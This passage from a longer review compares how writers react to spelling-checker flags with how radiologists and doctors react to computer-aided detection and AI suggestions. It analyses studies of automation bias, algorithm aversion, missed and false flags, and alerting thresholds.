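If missing a spelling error is about as bad as spoiling a correct word, a writer should act on any flag that is more likely right than wrong. If missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, an image reader should recall anyone whose probability of cancer is above about 2%. In the earlier example, 1.3% of the women flagged had cancer, so a flag alone would not justify a recall, but a flag on a slightly suspicious shadow might.

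Finally, radiologists sign their reports, and a woman may sue if they miss her cancer. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents a mathematical model of a worker who wants to appear skilled and can either follow an algorithm's forecast or override it. Skilled workers have better information of their own, so they disagree with the algorithm more often, and overriding it becomes a sign of skill. As a result, the worker sometimes overrides the algorithm even when it is more accurate than the worker.

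The model predicts that people will override the algorithm more often as it becomes less certain. Overriding it then reduces accuracy less, and skilled workers disagree with it even more often. The paper compares this with a 2023 study of judges, 90% of whom did worse than an algorithm when they overruled its recommendation.

Fear of blame can also have the opposite effect. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) gives the example of an employee who defers to an algorithm's projections to avoid the personal consequences of being wrong. A radiologist might likewise recall a woman because of a prompt that looks false, since dismissing it would be hard to defend if she turned out to have cancer. Few writers face such a choice, because a finished letter doesn't show which underlines they ignored.

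### Experiments that vary the task

These differences are reasons to expect acceptance to change, but they do not show that it does. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) compared tasks directly in four online laboratory studies with over 1,400 participants and two online field studies with over 56,000. They found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective than for tasks that seem objective. *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), a shorter account of this work, explains that consumers often expect algorithms to do badly at tasks that humans approach with intuition or emotion.

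How objective a task seems can change. According to Boston University's summary of *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, the researchers ran two Facebook advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. One mentioned only the service, while the other added that objective, quantifiable data was the best way to choose a partner. People were more likely to click on the second advertisement.

A question can be uncertain without being subjective, which makes mammography hard to classify. Whether a woman has cancer is an objective question, but interpreting a faint shadow takes trained judgment. Radiologists who see reading mammograms as an intuitive skill might resist an automated aid more than those who see it as measurement.

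Later evidence does not always support the distinction. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) tested how people evaluate answers to objective and subjective questions about economics, varying what participants knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written the answers. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) note that hundreds of millions of people use music streaming services that promote their algorithmic recommendations, although taste in music is highly subjective.

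Medicine is one of the fields where people seem most reluctant to accept automated advice. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, summarize experiments they had published the year before. Participants were less likely to use health care from an AI than the same care from a human, and would pay more to switch from AI to a human than the other way round. In one experiment, participants chose among human and AI providers that differed in accuracy and price. Whether the provider was human affected their choices slightly more than accuracy did and far more than price did. But accuracy varied only from 81% to 87%, and it would probably have mattered more if the range had been wider.

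*Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) re-examines three of these experiments, on skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery. Participants had rated their preference on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant indifference. In all six comparisons where the AI performed better than the human, the average rating favoured the AI, ranging from 4.64 to 5.97. Accuracy also had two to three times as large an effect as replacing a human option with an AI.

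Longoni and colleagues replied that they had never claimed people always prefer a human. They see resistance to AI as one consideration that people weigh against others, such as price and performance. On either reading, participants preferred an accurate AI to a less accurate human, but less strongly than they preferred a human as accurate as the AI.

More recent surveys also find that patients care a great deal about performance. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to choose between pairs of imaginary clinic visits in which an AI diagnosed a rash from a photograph. People were 18 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present. Compared with visits where the AI performed worse than a general practitioner, they were 19 points more likely to choose visits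 where it matched one and 33 points more likely to choose visits where it outperformed specialists.

*Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, another US survey, found that 47% of respondents chose an AI clinic over a human doctor, and that proof the AI was more accurate than specialists increased the odds of choosing it by about half. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* quotes Dietvorst and Bharti's warning that winning people over in uncertain fields "is not a case of waiting until technology improves". Patients in these surveys did respond to better technology, but they were comparing providers in general and did not have to think about how unpredictable a diagnosis is.

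Findings conflict on how patients view the arrangement most like CAD, in which a doctor decides with an AI's help. In one of Longoni's experiments, people were content to use an AI if a human oversaw its decisions. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a review, likewise found that most patients in nine studies preferred a doctor who used AI to either one alone. But in *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, people trusted a doctor without AI most, then a doctor with AI, then AI alone. A patient's choice of who will treat them also differs from a radiologist's choice of whether to accept a prompt.

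### Choosing a method or judging a suggestion

The main objection to the case from uncertainty is that most of its evidence comes from studies in which participants choose a whole method in advance or say how willing they would be to use it. A writer or radiologist instead sees each flag and can accept one and reject the next. Someone who would never let a computer read mammograms on its own may still find its marks useful.

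This difference probably matters, because people object less to an algorithm when they keep some control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them, even slightly. A spelling checker and CAD both allow much more than a slight change, since the user can reject any flag.

Researchers also use the term algorithm aversion in different ways. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* notes that some apply it only when people reject an algorithm that is recognizably the best option, while others apply it to any basic disapproval of algorithms. Not everyone dislikes algorithms. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people divided about equally when asked to choose between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. For *People underestimate the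 errors made by algorithms*, Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) surveyed 3,086 people in Germany and found no consistent difference between the error rates respondents would accept from algorithms and from human experts. Respondents wanted fewer errors from both than they expected.

People can still be reluctant to accept suggestions when they judge them one at a time. Berger and colleagues found that people leaned toward their own opinion when an AI contradicted them, and radiologists also tend to give AI advice too little weight. These findings do not show that uncertainty causes the reluctance.

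The evidence from mammography suggests, if anything, the opposite. Readers in Alberdi's and Hartswood's studies seem to have relied on CAD most when they were in doubt. One explanation is that the mammography readers faced a different kind of uncertainty from Dietvorst and Bharti's participants. Dietvorst and Bharti made the outcome itself partly random, so no forecaster could be right every time, and participants had a reason to reject advice because they could still hope that their own guess would turn out to be right. A radiologist who can't interpret a shadow is unsure of their own judgment, and has a reason to seek advice because the software may have detected something they can't see.

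Writers also experience this second kind of doubt, for instance when choosing between "stationary" and "stationery". Grammar and style present many more doubtful cases, such as an optional comma or a sentence that the software flags as too long, and writers often can't settle these with a dictionary. Mammograms likewise include both obvious cancers and ambiguous shadows. Because both tasks include clear and doubtful cases, an experimenter could test the effect of uncertainty using writing alone, by comparing how the same writers respond to flags on plain misspellings, disputed grammar and matters of taste.

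## Responses to missing and false flags in image reading

Experienced mammogram readers who use current AI seem to repeat one of the writers' two errors and avoid the other. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 mammograms without help. Six weeks later, they interpreted the same mammograms with an aid from the company Lunit, which scored regions for suspicion from 0 to 100 and marked those scoring at least 10. Eye trackers recorded where the readers looked.

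The researchers chose mammograms on which the AI was often wrong. It had correctly flagged 26 cancers and missed 14, and it had falsely flagged 14 healthy women and left only six unflagged. On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. This 32-point drop is larger than those Alberdi and Taplin measured with early CAD. Galletta's strong writers also overlooked more unflagged errors with the checker on.

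The false flags, however, did not lead the readers to recall more healthy women. On the 14 healthy women with false flags, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, whereas Galletta's students spoiled more correct text with the checker on. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Taib and colleagues suggest that readers "may dismiss false-positive suggestions" and that manufacturers should therefore focus on reducing missed cancers.

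### A general drop in recalls

Dismissing the false flags can't fully explain the change in specificity. A reader who ignored every false flag would make the same decisions as without the AI, and specificity would stay at 21%. Something else must have made the readers less inclined to recall these women.

The readers may simply have recalled fewer women in the second session, whether or not the women had cancer. That would both lower sensitivity on the missed cancers and raise specificity on the healthy women. A large drop was possible because the readers had recalled 79% of these healthy women without the AI.

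Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much a general drop in recalls could explain. With the AI, recalls fell from 71% to 39% of the women whose cancers it missed and from 79% to 61% of the healthy women it falsely flagged. These rates put the readers' cut-off for recall, c, at about −0.68 without the AI and 0 with it. If the flags had made no difference beyond this rise in the cut-off, the readers would have recalled 45% of the women with missed cancers and 55% of the healthy women, rather than 39% and 61%.

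On this estimate, a general drop accounts for most of both results. The remaining differences are in the direction of the AI's advice. Readers recalled slightly fewer women than expected when the AI had missed a cancer, and slightly more when it had flagged a healthy woman. The false flags may therefore have misled the readers a little, as the checker's false flags misled the students. But the calculation relies on medians from ten readers, and a gap of six points could easily be due to chance.

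The AI may not have caused the drop. All ten readers went through the set without it first, and they may have been less wary the second time. If half of them had started with the AI, the researchers could have separated its effect from the effect of the order.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found a similar drop with the same company's software, session order and six-week gap. Their three radiologists assessed 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and discussed any that a reader had marked as suspicious. With the AI, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. These figures correspond to a rise in c from about −0.2 to +0.2 and in d′, a measure of the radiologists' ability to tell the two groups apart, from about 1.3 to 1.8. In individual readings, the radiologists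 changed their assessment from suspicious to normal 168 times and from normal to suspicious six times.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was in the set and, without realizing it, became more willing to recall women. But the software's alerting threshold suited ordinary screening, where few women have cancer, and its advice moved the radiologists back toward that threshold. The researchers distinguish this shift toward the software's own balance of missed cancers and false flags from a general increase in errors caused by following wrong advice. The shift may be useful in a screening programme, because it makes readers more consistent with one another. The same may have happened in Taib's study, where an even larger share of the women, 40 of 60, had cancer.

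Some of the false flags may also have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie describes a healthy woman whom six of the ten readers wanted to recall when reading without the AI, but only two when reading with it. The AI had placed three marks on her mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues counted an examination as suspicious only if it scored 40 or more, the threshold at which the software's specificity matched that of an average radiologist. By that standard, a reader who saw a score of 35 and did not recall the woman was agreeing with the software. If many of the false flags had such low scores, the rise in specificity is weak evidence that readers resist bad advice.

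The most useful comparison would be with healthy women whom the AI had not flagged. If the second session made the readers less willing to recall women in general, they should have recalled fewer of these women too. The set included only six such women, too few to tell with confidence whether this happened.

### What the eye trackers recorded

Gaze data can help show whether readers overlook unflagged cancers because they search less or because they settle their doubts by checking for a flag. On the cancers the AI had missed, Taib's readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. On the healthy women with false flags, their average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with the AI and 0.56 without it. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes the researchers, who attributed the undetected cancers to "reduced search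 effort and fewer pauses" and described the readers' review of false flags as more superficial.

These differences are statistically significant but small. Over 30 seconds, the lower rate means about 13 fixations instead of 14, which hardly seems enough to explain a fall in sensitivity from 71% to 39%. A rate for a whole case also does not show whether the reader looked at the cancer. A reader who saw a shadow, found no mark on it and moved on could produce the same figures as one who never looked at it.

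Hall also reports that the readers' gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. This counts against the idea that they merely hurried through a familiar set, since they should then have looked less at the correctly flagged cancers too. They could still have applied a stricter cut-off, because a person can look at an image in the same way but require more evidence before acting on it.

In another eye-tracking study, Jessie Gommers of Radboud University Medical Center and colleagues found a clearer shift of attention. Radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it had flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. They still detected cancer more accurately overall, RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports. Looking less at unflagged tissue is worthwhile as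 long as the AI flags most cancers, but it leaves radiologists less time to find the others.

The changes of mind that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues recorded fit the other explanation better. Of the 168 readings that went from suspicious to normal, 161 concerned women whom the radiologist had rated in the middle of a five-point scale of suspicion. One reader switched to normal for 29% of the distortions in breast tissue, which can be subtle, but for only 8% of the calcifications, which tend to be more conspicuous. These radiologists had seen something in the first session and were unsure about it. When they saw the AI's assessment, they more often decided that it was harmless, and they were right about two times in three.

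### When the aid proposes an answer

Radiologists follow wrong advice far more readily in experiments where the aid proposes a rating. Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast findings. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) explains that the radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

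When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

No AI produced the suggestions, so the researchers could decide exactly when the advice would be wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the radiologists believed they were testing a new product, so the experiment measured their response to what they took for an algorithm's advice. The initial run of correct suggestions made the supposed AI credible and probably made the radiologists readier to follow the later errors. A product with a visible record of mistakes might have had less influence.

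The fall from 80% also overstates the harm done by the wrong suggestions, because the 80% was achieved with correct suggestions rather than with none. Radiologists working alone would presumably have rated fewer mammograms correctly, since the correct suggestions must have helped in some cases. A wrong category also does not always lead to a wrong decision. BI-RADS 1 means that the mammogram is normal and BI-RADS 2 that it shows something harmless, so a radiologist who confuses them won't recall a healthy woman.

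Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan and colleagues made the wrong advice harder to detect. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026), they secretly moved 30% of a real AI system's suggestions up or down by one category. Six breast radiologists assessed 200 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, first alone and later with the system. When the radiologists saw an altered suggestion before making their own assessment, they followed it in 36.1% of cases. When they saw it afterwards, they abandoned a correct first assessment for the wrong suggestion in 33.9% of cases.

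In the Milan experiment, making an unaided first judgment gave radiologists almost no protection against bad AI advice. This step is part of reading with classic CAD but not of writing with a spelling checker. The experiment had six radiologists and an unusually high rate of AI errors, so it can't show how often radiologists in a clinic would accept bad advice after making their own judgment.

### Wrong diagnoses on electrocardiograms

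Doctors have worked with computer-generated answers for much longer in cardiology. Most machines that record an electrocardiogram, a trace of the heart's electrical activity, also print a suggested diagnosis. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, by Novotny, Bond and colleagues, 15 junior doctors training in cardiology and 15 training in other specialties read the same 100 electrocardiograms three times. In one round, each electrocardiogram came with one suggested diagnosis, and half of these suggestions were wrong. The doctors accepted nearly nine in ten of the correct suggestions. The cardiology trainees also accepted 30.7% of the wrong ones, and the other trainees accepted 42.3%.

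In *Automation bias in medicine*, Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018) report that a wrong automated diagnosis reduced accuracy by 43% among cardiology trainees and 59% among the other doctors. Unlike Dratsch's figures, these come from an experiment in which the same doctors also read the electrocardiograms unaided.

Records suggest that such errors also occur in ordinary practice. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 patients in Swedish primary care whom software had diagnosed with one of these two heart-rhythm disorders. The diagnosis was wrong for 89 of them. Doctors failed to correct 36 of these errors (40%), and 12 patients received unnecessary drugs to prevent blood clots. In *Black Box Warning*, Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) cite another study in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a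 quarter of cases.

A wrong computer diagnosis can also change the treatment doctors recommend without significantly changing their own diagnoses. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 junior doctors heard a short case description and read one electrocardiogram. Some copies included a computer diagnosis that wrongly reported acute ischemia, a sudden lack of blood supply to the heart. The doctors who saw it were not significantly more likely to diagnose ischemia, but 30% of them recommended a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of the others.

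The difference persisted among doctors who had themselves read the trace as showing ischemia, with 54% recommending the procedure if the computer agreed with them and 25% if they had no computer reading. The printed diagnosis seems to have given them the confidence to act on their own opinion. Recording only their diagnoses would have missed this effect. The result is based on a single electrocardiogram.

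### Marking a place or giving an answer

False flags seemed to do little harm in Taib's experiment, while wrong suggestions did a lot of harm in Dratsch's, possibly because the advice took different forms. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests why the form might matter. A reader can easily check a mark on an image by inspecting the marked spot, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one from scratch, so a busy doctor may accept it instead. The review presents this as an untested hypothesis and applies it mainly to AI systems that write out a diagnosis in fluent language.

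In the last round of their study, Novotny and colleagues gave doctors four possible diagnoses for each electrocardiogram, always including the correct one. Both groups of doctors read more accurately with the four options than with no advice. Of the other forms of advice tested, only a single correct diagnosis helped more. The researchers believe that seeing several options discourages doctors from settling on their first idea and prompts them to compare diagnoses more carefully. But real software can't guarantee that the correct diagnosis will be on the list, and the doctors had already read the same 100 electrocardiograms twice.

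Pesapane's experiment gives some support too. In its final phase, the AI added a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image had most influenced its suggestion. The radiologists then followed 17.8% of wrong suggestions when the AI came first and 17.2% when it came second, about half as many as before. Again, this phase came last for everyone. The heatmaps may also have worked for a reason specific to this experiment. The researchers altered the suggested categories, and if they left the heatmaps unchanged, the two might sometimes have contradicted each other.

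The rest of the evidence fits less well. According to RSNA, Dratsch's pretend AI also had a heatmap, which the radiologists could switch on and off. They had a place to check and still followed most of the wrong suggestions. Taib's aid attached a score to each mark, which gave its readers something close to an answer. The two experiments are therefore not a clean comparison of marks with answers.

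False marks can also mislead people when the AI proposes no diagnosis. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries) on 20 brain scans. The AI placed false marks on half of the scans. Each radiologist read every scan both with and without the marks, and in each session they had the marks for only half of the scans. The order of the sessions therefore can't explain the results, though it might in Taib's experiment.

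Without the AI, the three least experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings that there was no aneurysm at the places it would falsely mark. With the marks, they were certain in only seven, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of nine. The three most experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks. Most increases in suspicion concerned arteries that the same person had confidently called normal without the AI, so the false marks created new doubts and did not just strengthen existing ones.

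Kim and colleagues told the radiologists to look at the marks before anything else, and had first shown them five correct examples to build their trust. Dratsch's radiologists also saw only correct advice at the start. Taib's readers were mostly veterans with little experience of AI aids. Experience and expectations may therefore explain the contrast between the mammography experiments as much as the form of the advice does. Two of Kim's radiologists also said they would feel obliged to order another scan for a mark they did not believe, in case of legal trouble later.

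A spelling checker both marks words and proposes corrections. If proposed answers cause more commission errors than marks do, the errors made by the students in Galletta's study better predict errors with image aids that suggest a category than with those that only point to a region.

### Untrained people and rare cancers

Experiments with ordinary volunteers can show whether the difference between writers and radiologists comes from the people or the task. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) recruited people without medical training, mostly in their early twenties, for five experiments with 24 participants each. The researchers pasted tumours into some mammograms of healthy women, and participants pressed one of two keys to report whether they saw a tumour. In three of the experiments, a red box imitated a CAD prompt. It surrounded 60%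 of the cancers, appeared in the wrong place for another 20% and was absent for the remaining 20%. About a quarter of the healthy images also had a box.

Kunar and colleagues varied how often a target appeared. In the common condition, half the images contained one. In the rare condition, 2% of the images contained a cancer, which is still more than in real screening. Psychologists had already shown with other images that people miss many more targets when targets are rare, partly because they stop searching sooner. In the first two experiments, the cancer always looked the same. In the later experiments, participants had to look for any of four cancerous and four benign masses.

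| Share of cancers missed | Targets common | Targets rare |
|---|---|---|
| *One familiar cancer* | | |
| No aid in use | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| Aid in use, box on the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Aid in use, box in the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| Aid in use, no box | 1.7% | 25.8% |
| *Several kinds of mass* | | |
| No aid in use | 8.5% | 20.0% |
| Aid in use, box on the cancer | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Aid in use, box in the wrong place | 24.8% | 24.4% |
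| Aid in use, no box | 13.5% | 16.3% |

With one familiar cancer, rarity greatly increased omission errors. When cancers were common, participants missed only one percentage point more of the cancers the aid had not boxed than people without an aid did. When cancers were rare, the difference was almost 16 points. In the rare condition, only 20 of 3,750 images without boxes contained a cancer, so participants had good reason to expect nothing in them. Anyone who looked straight at these cancers could easily recognize them, so participants probably missed them because they stopped looking, as Galletta suspected of the strong writers.

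The pattern changes when there are several kinds of mass to look for. In the rare condition, participants with the aid missed 16.3% of the unboxed cancers, slightly fewer than the 20% missed by participants without it. They did worse only when the box was in the wrong place. But they also reported a mass on 32% of the healthy images without a box, compared with 13% for participants without the aid, and this greater readiness to report a mass would have helped them catch some unboxed cancers. These comparisons are between different groups of 24 people, which may differ for other reasons.

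Uncertainty about the target had a clearer effect on responses to false flags. When participants knew exactly what the cancer looked like, a false box made no significant difference, and they reported a cancer on fewer than 3% of healthy images. In the fourth experiment, participants had to look for several kinds of mass. In the rare condition, they wrongly reported one on 47% of healthy images with a box and 32% of those without. A separate group, who saw only the common condition, made fewer of these errors but showed the same tendency (11% and 7%). Laypeople searching mammograms can therefore make the same commission error as writers, but only when they are unsure what they are looking for.

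The aid also affected how participants judged the cancers they did find. In the fourth experiment, they correctly called 74% of these cancerous when the image had no box, but only 60% when a box was somewhere else on the image. Kunar and colleagues suggest that participants came to believe anything important would be inside the box, and so judged a mass outside it to be benign.

Radiologists have far more training than laypeople, and Kunar and colleagues caution that it may protect them. They review conflicting evidence on whether rarity affects medical readers. In one study, radiologists missed more cancers when the researchers slipped the cases into their routine work than when cancers were common. In another, varying how often abnormalities appeared on medical images made little difference. If radiologists respond to rarity as laypeople do, experiments in which half or more of the women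 have cancer will underestimate how often readers overlook unflagged cancers in screening.

Of the two errors writers make with spelling checkers, overlooking what the aid has not flagged occurs more consistently in image reading. Both veteran radiologists and untrained volunteers do this, though Taib's figures probably include a general drop in recalls. People commonly act on false flags when the aid proposes a rating or diagnosis. They also act on false marks when they are inexperienced or unsure what the target looks like. Tests using marks alone have not clearly shown this error in veteran mammogram readers, but only a few have taken part so far.

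## Skill, difficulty and how readily the aid raises a flag

Skill does not always protect people from an aid's mistakes. In Dratsch's study, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong ratings better than inexperienced ones did, but in Galletta's study, strong writers' performance suffered more than weak writers' when the checker missed an error. Experience also differs from ability, since someone can read mammograms for years without becoming especially good at it. A British trial of CAD allows a closer look at ability because it recorded how well each reader did without help.

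### A trial with no average effect

The trial's organizers wanted to know whether less qualified readers, especially radiographers, could replace a radiologist as the second reader if they had CAD. They had 30 consultant radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians examine mammograms from 180 women, 60 of whom had cancer. Screening had detected 40 of the cancers and missed the other 20, which a panel of radiologists later judged to be oversights. Alberdi and colleagues explain that each reader examined all the cases twice, once with CAD and once without, in random order and at least a week apart.

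Taylor, Champness and colleagues, in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, reported that computer-aided detection (CAD) made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity. Readers may have ignored CAD, or it may have improved some decisions and worsened others.

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the trial to find out. They gave each cancer a difficulty score, d, which is the share of readers who missed it without CAD. All 50 readers had recalled 18 of the 60 women with cancer, so those cancers had a difficulty of 0. The average was 0.24. They also gave each reader a score for ability, s, based on the readings without CAD:

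s = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls every woman with cancer and no healthy woman scores 1, and one who recalls women at random scores 0. The readers' scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76.

The researchers then used logistic regression, a standard method for modelling yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how likely a reader of ability s was to recall a woman whose cancer had difficulty d. They did this separately for readings with and without CAD, and subtracted one estimate from the other:

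impact of CAD = p(recall with CAD) − p(recall without CAD)

The impact of CAD was positive for readers of middling ability and easier cancers, and negative for the best readers. To check this against the actual decisions, the researchers separated out six stronger readers, who scored at least 0.65, and 15 difficult cancers, which at least half of the readers had missed. With CAD, the 44 weaker readers' recall rate for women with easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six stronger readers' recall rate for women with difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7).

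This may be because CAD had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 difficult ones. Its marks could therefore alert weaker readers to most of the 10% of easier cancers they missed when working alone. On the difficult cancers, CAD's sensitivity was 27%, compared with 40% for the stronger readers working alone. When the stronger readers used CAD, their sensitivity fell to about 26%, almost the same as CAD's. The weaker readers found only 29% of the difficult cancers without CAD, so they had less to lose by relying on it.

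The table below shows how such effects can cancel out. It applies the two changes to 50 readers and 60 cancers, or 3,000 decisions, and assumes CAD had no effect on other combinations of readers and cancers. Only the number of stronger readers varies.

| Stronger readers among the 50 | Correct recalls gained by weaker readers | Correct recalls lost by stronger readers | Net change | Change in average sensitivity |
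|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (as in the trial) | 32 | 13 | +19 | +0.6 points |
| 12 | 27 | 26 | +1 | 0.0 points |
| 25 | 18 | 54 | −36 | −1.2 points |

With 12 stronger readers, CAD would have changed more than 50 decisions, but its average effect would have been almost exactly zero. With the trial's six, the average gain is too small to distinguish from chance. Povyakalo and colleagues conclude that the same software could help or harm overall, depending on who uses it and which cancers they face.

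### How firm the reanalysis is

The harm to stronger readers amounts to about 13 recalls out of 89 decisions by six people. Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. They chose the cutoffs for ability and difficulty after seeing where CAD's impact changed, which tends to make differences between groups look larger than they are. The confidence intervals do not account for this.

Luck could also account for part of the drop. People chosen for their high scores usually do somewhat worse the next time, because some of them were lucky the first time. The researchers picked the six stronger readers by their results without CAD and used the same results as the baseline for judging CAD's effect. They doubt that this mattered much, because readers' ability scores were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity. At worst, if the six readers' lead on the difficult cancers had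 been entirely luck, they would have lost about ten of the 14.5 points on a second reading even without CAD. The true share is probably smaller.

It is also unclear whether unmarked cancers caused the harm. Povyakalo and colleagues analysed the cancers CAD had marked correctly separately from those it had not, and found no statistically significant effect in either set. In the regression estimates, the largest drop for correctly marked cancers was from 71% to 28%, for the reader with the highest ability score. An estimate for one reader at the edge of the data is weak evidence, but a missing flag can't explain a drop on cancers that were flagged. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that when a mammogram has many obviously false prompts, readers may discount a correct one.

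In a more detailed analysis of the same trial, Alberdi and colleagues reviewed 5,839 reports on the women with cancer, in which readers had marked the areas that concerned them. Readers were more likely to examine a cancer and to judge it malignant when CAD had prompted it, and less likely to do either when it had not.

False prompts also made readers more likely to classify harmless features as cancer, and this effect was larger than the benefit of correct prompts for classifying real cancers. Experienced mammogram readers therefore respond to false marks, even though CAD did not significantly change their specificity in the trial. These false prompts could not cause needless recalls, because every woman in the analysis had cancer.

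### One checker at two settings

Gadala and colleagues designed their spelling experiment to test whether the best alerting threshold depends on the user's ability and the difficulty of the text. The British trial and Galletta's letter gave them reason to expect that it would. They did not predict which threshold would suit which users, arguing that this would depend on how many words of each kind a particular group found hard.

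The 47 participants, 36 of them students, each edited four passages averaging 650 words, on subjects such as how to save a wet phone. They had six minutes for each of the two easy passages and nine for each of the two difficult ones. The difficult passages contained more words that have unusual spellings, such as "bourgeois", or follow rules that people often get wrong, such as the doubled consonant in "thinned". Most misspellings swapped commonly confused letters, as in "disbeleive", rather than imitating typing slips.

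Gadala and colleagues told participants that the checker could detect wrongly used words as well as non-words, but sometimes made mistakes. Each participant used a sensitive setting for one easy and one difficult passage, and a more specific setting for the others. The researchers presented the settings as two different checkers and randomized their order. For passages of the same difficulty, both settings made the same total number of mistakes.

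| Per passage | Easy, sensitive | Easy, specific | Difficult, sensitive | Difficult, specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 13 | 13 | 17 | 17 |
| Correct flags | 13 | 7 | 17 | 10 |
| Missed targets | 0 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| False flags | 9 | 3 | 12 | 5 |
| Total mistakes by the checker | 9 | 9 | 12 | 12 |

On average across all participants, the aid's setting made little difference to the number of errors left in a passage. In an easy passage, participants left 6.8 errors with the sensitive setting and 7.5 with the specific one. In a difficult passage, they left 11.6 and 12.0 respectively. These counts include misspellings that participants failed to correct and correct words that they made wrong.

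As in the British trial, the averages hid differences between people. The researchers split the participants at the median by the number of errors they left across all four passages. On easy passages, the abler editors left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while the weaker editors did better with the specific one. On difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive setting, and the abler editors did about equally well with both. This is a three-way interaction, because the effect of the setting depends on ability and difficulty together.

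The result for easy passages makes sense. The sensitive setting flagged six more misspellings than the specific setting, but also six more correct words. The extra flags help editors who can tell which words are misspelled, but other editors may introduce errors into some of the correct words.

The more skilled editors did not gain in the same way on difficult passages. Gadala and colleagues suggest that some words were so hard that even these editors could not correct them when the aid flagged them. This does not explain why weaker editors did better on these passages with the sensitive setting.

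Participants were poor judges of which checker helped them more. Of the 35 who preferred one of the two, about as many chose the one they had done worse with as the one they had done better with. The more skilled editors chose no better than the others, nor did people for whom the difference between the checkers was large. But nobody had told participants how many errors they had left in the text, so they could judge only by how the checkers seemed to behave.

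Gadala and colleagues cite two other experiments in which people also set their own thresholds imperfectly. In one, participants adjusted the threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time. In the other, they usually moved it in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

### Weighing the spelling result

The statistical evidence for these differences is weak. Gadala and colleagues tested in eight ways whether the better setting depends on ability, using two measures of ability, two ways of counting errors and two levels of difficulty. Only one test was significant, with a p-value of 0.040. Eight independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about a third of the time, although the exact probability is different here because the tests overlap.

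The three-way interaction has better support. Four tests of it, all on the same 47 people, gave p-values of 0.013, 0.037, 0.038 and 0.052. A common correction for running four tests would require a value below 0.0125, which the lowest just misses. The 30% reduction in errors has a p-value of 0.002, but it concerns one of several subgroups the researchers could have singled out.

The results also depend on how ability is measured. The total number of errors left in the passages is a problematic measure because it includes the results being compared. Someone who happened to do well with the sensitive setting was more likely to count as an able editor, which could make that setting look better for able editors. Luck with the specific setting could favour that setting in the same way. The two distortions cancel only if luck affects scores equally under both settings. On easy passages, scores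 varied more under the sensitive setting, so some of the 30% may be an artefact of the measure.

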